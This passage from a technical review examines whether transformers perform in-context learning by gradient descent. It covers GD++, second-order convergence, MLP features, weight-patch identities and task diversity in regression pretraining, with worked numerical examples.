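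"Gradient descent" may not be the best name for this computation. In ordinary gradient descent, the learning rate is fixed before any query is seen, and one updated model answers every query. Here the rate depends on the query, so there is no single updated model. The formula is also a constant times a weighted average of the labels, and that average is kernel smoothing in its usual normalised form. As with linear attention, the gradient description of a single layer is correct but optional. The more substantial finding is that softmax lets one layer fit curved boundaries between classes, which a model linear in x cannot do.

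The normalisation helps less with regression. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, any weighted average of the outputs lies between 2 and 4, while the correct answer is 6. An output matrix can rescale the average, but only by the same factor for every prompt.

### More layers and GD++

When von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention models with more than one layer, the models did better than a stack of constructed layers, each of which takes one gradient step. In both the two-layer and five-layer experiments, the model resembled gradient descent early in training and resembled it less later.

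They found a better match in a variant that they named GD++. Let $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, the matrix that describes how much the prompt's inputs vary in each direction. Each layer of GD++ takes an ordinary gradient step on the targets and at the same time changes every input:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\, x_j .$$

In the attention layer, this only requires the value matrix to pass on x as well as y and the projection to multiply the x part by −γ.

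Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, which gives S eigenvalues of very different sizes. The learning rate has to be low enough for the largest eigenvalue, which makes progress slow in the direction of the smallest. The transformation in GD++ changes each eigenvalue λ into $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. Suppose the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. With the best constant rate, a gradient step leaves 80 per cent of the error. With γ = 0.08, the transformation changes the eigenvalues to 0.71 and 0.85, and the next step, at its own best rate, leaves 9 per cent.

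The right γ depends on the typical size of S, which grows with the number of demonstrations. In trained two-layer models that applied the same layer twice, γ was 0.179 for prompts with 10 demonstrations, 0.099 for 25 and 0.029 for 100. For 25 demonstrations, von Oswald and colleagues calculated that values above 0.1 would quickly make the eigenvalues very unequal again, so the learned value was just below the point where the method fails.

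For a five-layer model with separate weights in each layer, GD++ needed a separate learning rate and γ for each layer, ten fitted numbers in all. It then matched the trained model almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero.

The good fit of GD++ invites suspicion, because the researchers devised it after seeing that gradient descent did not fit, and it has more adjustable parameters. One-layer models show no sign of GD++ because a layer's change to the inputs affects only the layers after it. In a one-layer model γ therefore has no effect on the prediction, and in the five-layer model the fifth γ has none either.

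The more general charge of curve-fitting is also weak, because few alternatives were available. Each layer in the five-layer model has two effective matrices of 11 by 11 entries, so the whole model has 1,210 effective weights. But the inputs and hidden weights in these experiments have the same distribution in every coordinate, and reversing the sign of any coordinate leaves that distribution unchanged. If the trained weights respect these symmetries, each layer has only three free numbers. One of them multiplies products of y values, and setting it to zero gives GD++. GD++ is therefore close to the most general algorithm that such a layer can implement, which makes it an unsurprising description rather than an arbitrary one. For the same reason, the good fit is only modest evidence that training favours gradient descent over other algorithms, since the architecture excluded most of the others.

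Evidence from the weights is mixed. In models that apply one layer repeatedly, the trained matrices contain the extra diagonal block that GD++ needs, and averaging the trained and constructed weights does not raise the loss. In the five-layer model with separate weights, averaging did raise the loss, except with some random seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to scaling, because a change of scale in one layer can be offset in the next and their correction treats each layer separately. This is plausible, since two networks that compute the same function can still have a poor average, but the five-layer claim is still supported only by similar outputs. Some tests outside the training range are also less informative for models with more than two layers. The researchers clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 for both the transformer and GD++, so both losses level off for very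 large inputs.

### First-order and second-order methods

Akyürek and colleagues compared trained transformers with textbook algorithms and found that the predictions of shallow models were closest to a gradient step, while those of larger models were closer to ridge regression or least squares. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, summarise the end point as convergence towards the Bayes-optimal predictor, the best possible one for the distribution of tasks. This does not show which algorithm the larger models run, because gradient descent also reaches the least-squares solution after enough steps.

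The speed of convergence is more informative. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used it to distinguish first-order methods, which rely on the gradient alone, from second-order methods, which also correct for curvature (for squared error, the matrix S). Their main example of a second-order method is Iterative Newton, which improves an estimate M of the inverse of S:

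$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k \sum_i y_i x_i .$$

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), S is 5 and the sum of the products is 10. Starting from M = 0.1, Iterative Newton estimates the slope as 1, 1.5, 1.875, 1.992 and then 1.99997. Each iteration squares the relative error. For gradient descent from the same starting slope, with a rate that halves the error at each step, the sequence begins 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875. Gradient descent needs 15 steps to become as accurate as Iterative Newton is after four iterations. In general, each further Newton iteration roughly doubles the number of gradient steps needed to match it.

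Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with softmax attention and MLPs in the same way as Garg and colleagues, on functions of 20 variables with up to 40 demonstrations. They froze the model and fitted a new output layer to each layer's activations to get 12 successive predictions for each prompt. For each layer, they then found how many steps of Newton's method or gradient descent produced the most similar errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more iterations of Newton's method. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. After layer 9, both the transformer and Newton's method had practically reached the least-squares solution.

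The 12-layer transformer also closely matched Newton's method on prompts where the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. Half of the eigenvalues of the input covariance were 100 and half were 1, and the directions changed at random from prompt to prompt. No fixed preconditioner can correct for this, so the one-layer theory doesn't explain the result. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as for inputs that varied equally in all directions.

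This is strong evidence against the model taking one plain gradient step per layer, because 12 such steps cannot match the result of 2,000. It is much weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because BFGS, which also uses curvature, showed the same linear relationship with the layers. Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They also show only that the outputs match, and the fitted output layers are a kind of probe.

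Their theoretical construction does not describe the trained model either. It needs k + 8 layers for k iterations, so 21 iterations would take 29 layers, but the trained model had 12. It also replaces softmax with ReLU, a simpler function, and lets every position attend to every other, whereas the trained model could attend only to earlier positions. The proof does show that second-order convergence is possible with vectors whose size grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. This fits an experiment in which models with one head per layer could imitate least squares on 20 inputs when their vectors had 32 or 64 entries, but failed with smaller vectors.

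The disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is smaller than the names of the algorithms suggest. After k steps of plain gradient descent, the estimated weights depend on powers of S up to about k. As Fu and colleagues point out, k iterations of Newton's method involve powers of order $2^k$, which is why it can be so much faster. The highest power also grows exponentially in GD++. Each layer transforms the inputs with S, and the next layer computes a new S from the transformed inputs, so the highest power roughly triples with each layer.

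GD++ can also match the speed of a second-order method. With a suitable γ in each layer, its transformation is, up to a change of scale, a known iteration for making all eigenvalues equal. If the square roots of two eigenvalues are 1 and 0.8, the gap between the roots shrinks (after rescaling) from 0.2 to 0.056, 0.005 and 0.00003 over three layers. Once the eigenvalues are equal, a single gradient step reaches the least squares solution. Since the transformation shrinks the inputs, γ has to increase from layer to layer. This would explain why, in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, a model that applied one layer ten times did worse than a five-layer model with its own γ in each layer.

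Fu and colleagues acknowledge a similar point in a footnote, citing later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) as support for their own claim. In that work, a variant of gradient descent implicitly approximates the inverse and reaches second-order rates. Whether GD++ is a first-order method therefore depends on whether the change to the inputs counts as part of the optimiser. As a method for the original regression problem, it uses curvature and belongs with the second-order methods. Transformers take one step of gradient descent per layer only if "gradient descent" includes such corrections.

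Near the solution, one layer of GD++ achieves about as much as one Newton iteration, while each middle layer of the GPT-2 model achieved about as much as three. The GPT-2 model had eight heads and an MLP in every layer, and neither research group identified what these contribute to the extra speed. However, von Oswald and colleagues trained a 12-layer model with MLPs and four heads of linear attention, without LayerNorm, and found that it closely resembled 12 steps of GD++.

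### MLPs and nonlinear functions

An MLP can extend the gradient-descent account to nonlinear functions. If it first turns each input x into a vector of features m(x), linear attention can take a gradient step on

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W m(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2 .$$

The implicit model is still linear in its weights W, but its predictions can be a nonlinear function of x. The similarity of two inputs is now $m(x)^\top m(x')$, so this is another kernel method. Training shapes the whole kernel through the MLP, whereas with softmax attention it shapes only the kernel's width.

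Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves, $y = a\sin(x + \rho)$. Each prompt had its own amplitude a and phase ρ, and contained ten points with x between −5 and 5. Their model expanded each token to 40 entries, applied an MLP with 160 hidden units, and ended with one linear attention layer. For comparison, they trained a second MLP whose output layer took one explicit gradient step on each prompt's points. The two models started from the same random weights. After training, they made almost the same predictions both before and after the final step.

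The task is easier than it may seem, because

$$a\sin(x+\rho) = (a\cos\rho)\,\sin x + (a\sin\rho)\,\cos x .$$

Every function in the family is a weighted sum of sin x and cos x. An MLP that supplies these two features reduces the problem to linear regression with two unknown weights. The trained MLP may not use exactly these features, but it learned its features from sine waves, and the prompt only determines how to combine them. The experiment shows that a gradient step on learned features can handle a family of nonlinear functions seen in training, but it does not test functions that those features don't suit.

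In this comparison, the final layer also has few alternatives to a gradient step, because it is a single linear attention layer. The formula above assumes that the MLP changes only the inputs, but in the trained model the MLP processed x and y together, so it could also change the targets. Von Oswald and colleagues leave to future work what role such changes play and how MLPs and attention interact in deep models.

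MLPs can be useful for linear functions too. Xie and colleagues found that linear attention lacks a good starting guess when the hidden weights have a nonzero mean. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, 2024) analyses a block in which an MLP with no nonlinearity follows the attention layer, and relates it to a gradient step from a learned starting point. The attention layer can compute each demonstration's error relative to some initial weights $\beta$, but it has no general way to add the initial guess $\beta^\top x_q$ to the prediction for the query input $x_q$. The MLP acts directly on the query token, so it can compute this guess and add it.

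MLPs have another use in the construction by Akyürek and colleagues, where they carry out multiplications needed for ridge regression, as Hagiwara (2025) notes in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning*. Linear attention always multiplies three matrices computed from the prompt, so it can't produce the product of just two unless the prompt contains a suitable filler, such as an identity matrix. Hagiwara shows that adding trainable constants to the three matrices removes this restriction. Models that behave the same could therefore divide the computation between attention and MLPs quite differently.

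Attention can also fit nonlinear functions without an MLP. Dragutinović and colleagues build on work by Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in which the attention layer itself applies a kernel to the tokens and performs gradient descent on a function rather than on a list of weights. A full transformer has both MLPs and softmax attention, so we can't tell from a good fit to a nonlinear function which of them made it possible.

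### The claims after each change

The claim about mechanism that holds up best is that successive layers improve an estimate held in the activations. The claim about error changes most with depth, since the 12-layer models come close to the error of least squares and a single linear layer cannot.

| Change | What held | What had to change |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax in one layer | the layer can approximate a gradient step | it needs two heads, and the match is looser |
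| Separate x and y tokens | the model matches one gradient step | it needs an extra layer for copying, which trained only with softmax |
| Several layers of linear attention | each layer reduces the remaining error | the layers also transform the inputs, as in GD++ |
| Twelve layers with softmax and MLPs | predictions improve through the layers until they approach least squares | convergence is far too fast for one plain gradient step per layer |
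| An MLP before linear attention | the attention layer takes a gradient step on a linear model | the model is linear in learned features of x and not in x itself |

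## Does rewriting a forward pass as a weight update show that a model learns by gradient descent?

Softmax, depth and MLPs all made trained transformers match gradient descent less closely. Other papers start from algebra rather than training, and rewrite the effect of a prompt as a change to a weight matrix. This identity holds for any weights, and these papers describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Two versions have been influential, one for a single attention head and one for a whole transformer block.

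### The dual form of attention

As in the toy construction, gradient descent on a linear layer adds one matrix $e_i x_i^\top$ to the weights for each training example, where $x_i$ is the input and the error signal $e_i$ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output times minus the learning rate. For a new input x, the trained layer gives

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big)x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

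The last sum is linear attention, with the $x_i$ as keys, the $e_i$ as values and x as the query vector.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied this equation in reverse. They wrote the output of a linear attention head for a query vector q as

$$\Big(W_{\mathrm{ZSL}} + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q ,$$

where the sum covers the tokens of the demonstrations. $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ collects the terms from the other tokens, so it gives the head's output when there are no demonstrations (zero-shot learning). Because the values $v_i$ take the place of the error signals, Dai and colleagues call them "meta-gradients".

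However, attention values need not come from a loss, as error signals do. Suppose a layer has weight 1 and a training example has input 1 and target 1. The prediction is already right, so a gradient step changes nothing, but an attention head with key 1 and value 2 still adds 2 to the weight. Values can act as errors if earlier layers have written errors into the tokens, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, but this requires particular weights. The dual form holds for all weights, and it assigns a "meta-gradient" to every token in a demonstration, including punctuation.

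The rewriting also holds only for linear attention. Dai and colleagues leave out softmax to simplify a qualitative analysis. With softmax, the attention weights have to sum to one, so adding demonstrations reduces the weight on every other token. This changes the zero-shot term, so the output is no longer a fixed starting point plus an update.

Dai and colleagues support the analogy with four properties that in-context learning shares with fine-tuning. Both use the same examples, in the same order, and act through the attention keys and values. These three similarities follow from the fine-tuning procedure they chose for the comparison, which takes one step per demonstration in prompt order and updates only the key and value matrices. The fourth property, that both perform gradient descent, is the claim in dispute. Their measurements on two GPT models are separate evidence. They also added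 momentum, a standard refinement of gradient descent, to the attention values, and the resulting models outperformed ordinary ones. The analogy can evidently lead to useful designs, though momentum here is a running average of the values, which might help for other reasons.

### Moving the context into the MLP

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, kept softmax and placed the weight change in the MLP instead. Let a be the attention output for the query token without any context, and let d be the change that the context makes. The first matrix of the MLP, W, then produces W(a + d). To get the same result from a alone, we need a matrix Δ with (W + Δ)a = W(a + d), which means Δa = Wd. One solution is

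$$\Delta = \frac{(Wd)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

because $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$. For example, take W = [1, 2], a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With context, W(a + d) = 1 + 2 = 3. For the other side, Wd = 2, so Δ = [2, 0] and the new matrix is [3, 2]. Multiplying it by a also gives 3.

The rest of the MLP depends on its input only through this product, and the bias stays the same, so its output is identical too. The matrix Δ has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. These papers call such a weight change a patch. In blocks with a residual connection, the attention output also bypasses the MLP, so a second patch adds d to the MLP's final bias.

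The derivation requires only that a is not zero. It doesn't depend on how the attention layer computes d, and Dherin and colleagues point out that a recurrent network could replace the layer. Many other patches would also work. In the example, [2, t] gives the right answer for every t. In a later version of the paper, Dherin and colleagues prove that the formula gives the one with the smallest sum of squared entries.

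### Later blocks and pretrained models

The original theorem covers the last token in a single block. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to every position, to later blocks, and to blocks that apply layer normalisation before the attention layer and before the MLP. Let f be the vector that enters the MLP when the block receives the query token alone, and $g_i$ the vector that enters it at position i when the block receives everything. The patch becomes

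$$\Delta_i = \frac{W(g_i - f)\,f^\top}{\lVert f\rVert^2}.$$

Normalisation and residual connections change f and $g_i$ but not the form of the patch. Again, the final bias compensates for the difference in the part that bypasses the MLP. The formula removes the context only from a block's own attention layer, so in later blocks the query's vector still carries information that earlier blocks took from the demonstrations.

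Both groups tested the identity on small transformers trained on linear functions of two variables. Dherin and colleagues first used a model with one block and compared its loss on full prompts with its loss on the query alone after patching. The two losses agreed at every checkpoint saved during training. The later version of their paper repeats the check with ten blocks. Innocenti and Achour also found a close match, using five blocks and 50 demonstrations. The identity held in their models with layer normalisation too, although these were harder to train on this task.

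They also compared the patches with one another and found that, within a prompt, the patches for different positions were related in a similar pattern from block to block. The last token's patches in different blocks showed no clear relation, but this is weak evidence about whether the blocks cooperate on one learning process, since the hidden units of one MLP do not correspond to those of another.

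*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the identity to pretrained language models. Models such as Gemma and Llama have no final bias to absorb d, so the second patch changes an output matrix or a vector of scaling factors instead. The procedure runs the model on the full prompt and records the output of every block. It then patches the blocks in order, until the model gives the same outputs without the prompt. The researchers had to recompute the patches for each new token.

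The patched Gemma 3 models produced the same tokens as the originals in 32-bit arithmetic. In a 16-bit format, the basic method matched 87.5 per cent of tokens and a more stable version matched all of them. The patched Falcon 7B matched the original on every token in both formats.

### Why the identity is not evidence of learning

The proof by Dherin and colleagues does not require trained weights, so a model with random weights satisfies the identity exactly, although it cannot learn anything useful from a prompt. In the experiments, the agreement held at every checkpoint, including the early ones, when the model had hardly learned the task. The experiments therefore confirm that the algebra and the code are correct, but the agreement would hold whatever was found about in-context learning.

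The rewrite also works when the prompt contains nothing to learn from. One of Goldwaser and colleagues' prompts is a request for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. It has no demonstrations, so there are no errors to reduce, but the patches reproduce its effect as exactly as they would for a list of solved examples. The extension to other positions has even weaker requirements. A patched block given only the query "Norway" can reproduce the original block's output at "Japan", because a suitable patch can make up for any difference between two nonzero inputs.

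Computing the patches also requires d, which comes from running the attention layer with the context and already contains everything the block gains from the demonstrations. A theory of in-context learning has to explain how the attention layer extracted this information, and the formula does not show that.

Dherin and colleagues do connect the patches to gradient descent. They add the context one token at a time, which gives a sequence of matrices $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$, and show that each change is a gradient step with learning rate $1/\lVert a\rVert^2$ on the loss

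$$L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(D_i^\top W), \qquad D_i = \lVert a\rVert^2\,(W_i - W_{i+1}).$$

This loss multiplies each entry of W by the corresponding entry of $D_i$ and adds up the results, so its gradient is $D_i$ whatever W is. But $D_i$ is the change that the step has to produce, rescaled and with its sign reversed, so any sequence of numbers can be written as gradient descent in this way. With a learning rate of one, a step on the loss −4W moves W from 1 to 5, and a step on the loss 4W moves it from 1 to −3. Neither loss has a minimum or measures how well W fits any data.

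In the later version of their paper, they acknowledge that the gradient-descent form is algebraic. Goldwaser and colleagues derive similar losses and maintain that the patches are "not merely algebraic rearrangements". That claim is hard to defend because the losses are constructed from the patches. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they write that the equivalence "does not imply that the transformer explicitly executes this exact learning algorithm".

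By contrast, von Oswald and colleagues specify a loss built from the data in the prompt, so their hypothesis can be shown to be false. Plain gradient descent did in fact describe their deeper models poorly.

Two further experiments by Dherin and colleagues look more like evidence of a learning process, but neither shows that the model learns by gradient descent. In the first, the patch changed less and less as they added demonstrations, as expected of gradient descent near convergence. However, softmax attention computes a weighted average, which usually changes little when one more item is added to many. In the second, they fine-tuned the MLP matrix of a one-block model on the demonstrations, one at a time, and the test loss fell in a similar way to the loss with patches. By the identity, the loss with patches is the model's ordinary loss on the prompt, so the experiment shows only that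 two methods of fitting a linear function both improve with more data.

### One patch per query

Fine-tuning produces one set of weights that serves every later query, whereas the patch depends on a and d, which both depend on the query. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a second query has a = (0, 1) and the same demonstrations change a by d = (1, 0). The correct output is again 3. With the patch from the first query, the matrix is [3, 2] and the output is 2, the same as with no demonstrations. This happens because the smallest patch has no effect on vectors at right angles to the a it was computed from.

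The second query's own patch is [0, 1]. In this example, the single update [2, 1] would work for both queries because it turns W into [3, 3]. A shared update would be a much better candidate for something the model has learned about the task, but the identity does not guarantee that one exists. With softmax attention, d generally varies with the query in a way that no single matrix can reproduce.

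For linear attention on regression prompts, however, Dherin and colleagues show in the later version of their paper that the implicit update becomes one gradient step on a least-squares loss. In the construction from the toy setting, a contains the query input, and a suitable W makes Wd equal to Ma, where M contains the weights after one gradient step from zero. M depends only on the demonstrations, so the same M works for every query. The smallest patch is $M a a^\top/\lVert a\rVert^2$, the part of the gradient step that acts on this query. The general formula is therefore compatible with gradient descent, but the gradient step comes from the attention weights in the construction. The evidence that training produces such weights still comes from the toy models.

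### What the identity is good for

Dherin and colleagues argue that their result improves on earlier theory because it covers ordinary attention and any kind of prompt. They suggest that in-context learning may depend less on the details of self-attention than on the fact that changing a neural network's weights can have the same effect as changing its input. They also relate the patches to model-editing methods. ROME, which changes single facts in a language model, also makes rank-one changes to MLP matrices, and the patch to the final bias resembles methods that steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. Goldwaser and colleagues treat the patches as a tool for examining how a prompt's content enters the weights. But many patches are possible, so the location and form of a patch partly reflect the researchers' choices. In theory, patching the last block alone could reproduce the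 effect of the whole prompt, though this is numerically unstable in practice.

A more practical aim is to store a prompt in the weights. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) replaces the separate patches with one fixed patch that minimises the error across representative examples. The best change to the bias is the average of the individual changes. Goldwaser and colleagues report that this approach has stored complex prompts well enough for the model to generate longer texts.

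Unlike the exact identity, a fixed patch can fail on new queries. If a patch fitted on some queries also worked on others from the same task, this would be evidence that the prompt's effect amounts to a single task model. It wouldn't show how the transformer arrived at that model, both because ridge regression or recognition of a familiar task could also produce a reusable patch and because the researchers fit the patch themselves.

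To support gradient descent in particular, researchers would need to define a loss using only the demonstrations, then use that loss to predict the patch before computing it. With a squared loss, a demonstration that the current implicit model already predicts correctly should contribute nothing to the next step, and changing its label should alter that step in proportion to the new error. An untrained copy of the same network would be a useful control because it satisfies the identity equally well, but its patches should not match these predictions.

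## What changes when a model is trained on text instead of regression problems?

Unlike the toy models, language models learn from books, web pages and code, which contain few lists of solved examples of a single task. Some researchers have studied this difference by making the regression data more limited or more structured. Others have looked for the features of text that lead to in-context learning.

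### The two objectives

In the toy setting, each training prompt uses its own function f, and training looks for the weights Θ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{f,\,x}\Big[\big(M_\Theta(x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_i) - f(x_i)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $M_\Theta$ is the transformer's prediction for $x_i$. Next-token prediction minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\Big[-\sum_t \log p_\Theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\Big],$$

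where $x_t$ is now the t-th token of a document and $p_\Theta$ is the probability the model gave it. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes this as a classification problem, in which the model assigns each context to the token that follows it. Many contexts have several good answers. For example, "the cat sat on the" could continue with "mat", "floor" or "couch".

Training on text instead of regression problems changes the data more than the loss function. Squared error is, up to constants, the log loss of a model that predicts a Gaussian distribution with fixed variance. The in-context regression objective is therefore close to next-token prediction on an unusual corpus, in which every document is a list of solved examples of one function.

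If every regression prompt has a new weight vector, the transformer cannot store that vector in its own weights. It can do better than predicting the average y only by using the demonstrations. On text, a model can lower its loss a great deal by storing grammar, common phrases and facts in its weights. Inferring a rule from earlier examples helps only where a document follows a rule of its own. If this is true of one token in a thousand, and inferring the rule lowers the loss on that token by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.002. A model trained on a very large corpus can still learn to infer such rules, but it is not guaranteed to.

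Shen and colleagues add that the in-context objective trains a model on the same family of tasks that researchers later test it on. The model also learns a fixed layout of pairs followed by a query, whereas a language model has to detect that a prompt contains pairs at all. They consider it misleading to call both abilities in-context learning.

The training objective does not fully determine what a model learns. In one regression experiment, transformers learned to solve new tasks even though recalling the tasks from training would have given a lower training loss.

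### Recalling old tasks and solving new ones

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited the training data to M weight vectors. They drew these vectors once, then built each training prompt from one of them, with fresh inputs and noise. Their main model was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer. Each prompt had up to 16 pairs with eight-dimensional inputs.

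Two ideal predictors served as benchmarks. Ridge regression is optimal when the weight vector could be any draw from a Gaussian distribution. If the vector must be one of the M training vectors, the optimum is a memoriser that averages them according to how well each fits the demonstrations:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\, w_m}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}} ,$$

where $E_m$ is the total squared error of the vector $w_m$ on the demonstrations and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance.

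The memoriser and ridge regression behave very differently on a new task. Suppose the training slopes were 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt contains the pair (1, 2.5) from a new function with slope 2.5. The memoriser estimates a slope of 2.96. If the same pair appears ten times, its estimate is almost exactly 3, because the extra data puts more weight on the wrong slope. Ridge regression estimates 2.0 from one copy of the pair and 2.44 from ten.

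With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser, close to optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and with 32,768 it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression. The memoriser was still much worse on new tasks at that point, so the transformer had not simply memorised enough vectors to cover the space.

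Raventós and colleagues then varied the amount of training while keeping the number of tasks fixed. More training made the model more like the memoriser below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, but more like ridge regression above it, even though the memoriser has the lower training loss. At 32,768 tasks, the standard training run had already included about 3,900 prompts per task.

The models above the threshold might have become memorisers with more training. To test this, the researchers trained a smaller model for four times as long, and its threshold did not move. With few tasks, this model first approached ridge regression and then moved away towards the memoriser. The turning point came later as the number of tasks, $M$, grew, roughly in proportion to $M^{0.47}$. With more than about 1,000 tasks, the model did not reach a turning point during the training run. This is fairly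 good evidence against undertraining, although no finite run can exclude a very late change.

A memoriser with blurred training vectors did worse than the transformer even when tuned to do as well as possible on new tasks, so imprecise memory does not explain the result either.

The threshold grew only in proportion to the number of inputs, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 inputs to about 65,000 for 32. A memoriser would need exponentially more tasks to cover the larger space. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Adding layers or widening the token vectors raised the threshold in small models, probably because they could then memorise more. If the same held for text, a larger language model would need a more varied corpus before it learned to solve new tasks. However, larger language models tend to learn more from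 demonstrations, which would be compatible with this result only if the variety of tasks in text is far above the threshold.

### An exact theory for one linear layer

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated how the error of a single linear attention layer depends on its training data. They used a simplified set of weights and let four quantities grow together: the input dimension d, the number of demonstrations ℓ, the number of training tasks k, and the number of training prompts n. The error then depends on three ratios, apart from the noise and any regularisation:

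$$\alpha = \frac{\ell}{d}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{k}{d}, \qquad \tau = \frac{n}{d^2} .$$

*Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) explains these scalings intuitively. A prompt needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $d$ to give a good estimate of how its inputs vary, and the training set needs about as many tasks to show how tasks vary. The number of training prompts must grow in proportion to the layer's roughly $d^2$ free parameters. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but the formulas closely match simulations with about 100 inputs.

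Lu and colleagues measure how much the layer depends on its training tasks by subtracting its error on those tasks from its error on new ones. Without noise, and in the limit of many demonstrations and training prompts, this gap is 1 − κ when κ, the ratio of training tasks to input dimensions, is below 1, and zero when κ is above 1. The targets have a variance of 1, so with half as many training tasks as input dimensions, half of the variance in a new task remains unexplained.

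The formula has a geometric explanation. If k is smaller than d, the training weight vectors lie in a k-dimensional subspace. In directions outside this subspace, the sum of the products $y_i x_i$ contains only sampling noise during training, so the layer learns to ignore them. On average, a new weight vector has a fraction 1 − κ of its squared length in those directions, and the layer misses that part. Once k reaches d, the training weight vectors span the whole space, so the layer no longer misses any direction.

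Lu and colleagues present this as a theoretical account of what Raventós and colleagues observed. Both thresholds grow in proportion to d, but their sizes are very different. For eight inputs, the linear theory puts the transition at eight tasks, about two thousand times fewer than in the experiment. Part of the difference is that the theoretical threshold marks where the gap between old and new tasks closes, while the experimental one marks where the effect of further training reverses. The linear layer also cannot store individual tasks. It can only specialise in a subspace, whereas a deep transformer can store separate vectors and recall them, so the theory explains a simpler kind of specialisation.

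The theory also predicts double descent. With little regularisation, the error peaks near $n = d^2$, the largest number of prompts that the layer can fit exactly. Lu and colleagues looked for this peak in softmax attention networks with and without MLPs, and fitted its position as a power of $d$. The theory predicts an exponent of 2. The fitted exponent was 1.66 for softmax attention alone, 2.13 for two blocks with MLPs, and 2.08 for three. In the two-block network, the gap between old and new tasks also closed at about the predicted number of tasks, or slightly before.

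This check is weaker than it looks because the matrices in these networks had about $d$ rows and $d$ columns, so the number of weights also grew as $d^2$. The peak may have followed the number of weights rather than the dimension of the task, and the two are not linked in this way in a language model. The networks were also typically trained for about 10,000 passes over a fixed training set, whereas language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. Lu and colleagues think double descent is unlikely to carry over to training on fresh data.

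### Structured tasks and correlated inputs

In these experiments, the weight vectors vary equally in every direction. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others, and those directions can differ between training and testing. Its formula splits the error into two parts, one of which measures how poorly the training and test tasks match.

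A simpler measure that illustrates the idea is the ratio of test-task variance to training-task variance, averaged over all directions. If the training variances are 1.5 and 0.5 and the test tasks have the same variances, the result is 1. If the two test variances are swapped, it is 1.67, because most of the test variance is now in the direction with less training variance. If all the test variance is in the first direction, it is 0.67, which is better than when the variances match.

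Letey and colleagues tested their full measure on a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and MLPs, trained on regression with 20 inputs. The measure's rank correlation with the transformer's error was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simpler measure, so most of the predictive success comes from the idea that test tasks should vary in the directions that were prominent in training. The theory also implies that extra training tasks can increase the error when the test tasks are poorly aligned with them. If training tasks are scarce, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test tasks can help.

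Another simplification is that the inputs in a prompt are independent of one another. Neighbouring words and sentences are not. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, let each input resemble the ones before it. If the query is still independent, ℓ correlated demonstrations are worth only

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent ones, where ρ is the noise variance and $k_2$ measures the correlation between inputs, with a value of 1 when there is none. Suppose neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.82, and that it decays exponentially with distance. With little noise, 100 demonstrations are then worth about 20.

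A query that resembles the latest demonstrations lowers the error. In experiments, this helped linear attention only modestly and softmax attention much more, probably because softmax attention can concentrate on the few demonstrations most similar to the query. The linear theory therefore becomes less accurate for ordinary transformers as the data become more like text, at least in this respect. The theory also assumes that correlations fade over a distance much shorter than the prompt, but a document's topic can affect its wording throughout.

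### Quantities with no clear counterpart in text

To apply these results to a language model, we would need values for the quantities in the formulas, and most of them are hard to define for text.

| Quantity | In the toy setting | In a text corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | number of entries in x | unclear; the width of the token vectors is not the number of unknowns in a task |
| Number of demonstrations | pairs in the prompt | easy to count in a test prompt, but few training documents consist of examples |
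| Number of tasks | distinct weight vectors | no agreed way to divide text into tasks |
| Number of training prompts | sequences used in training | unclear, since documents rarely have the format of a prompt |
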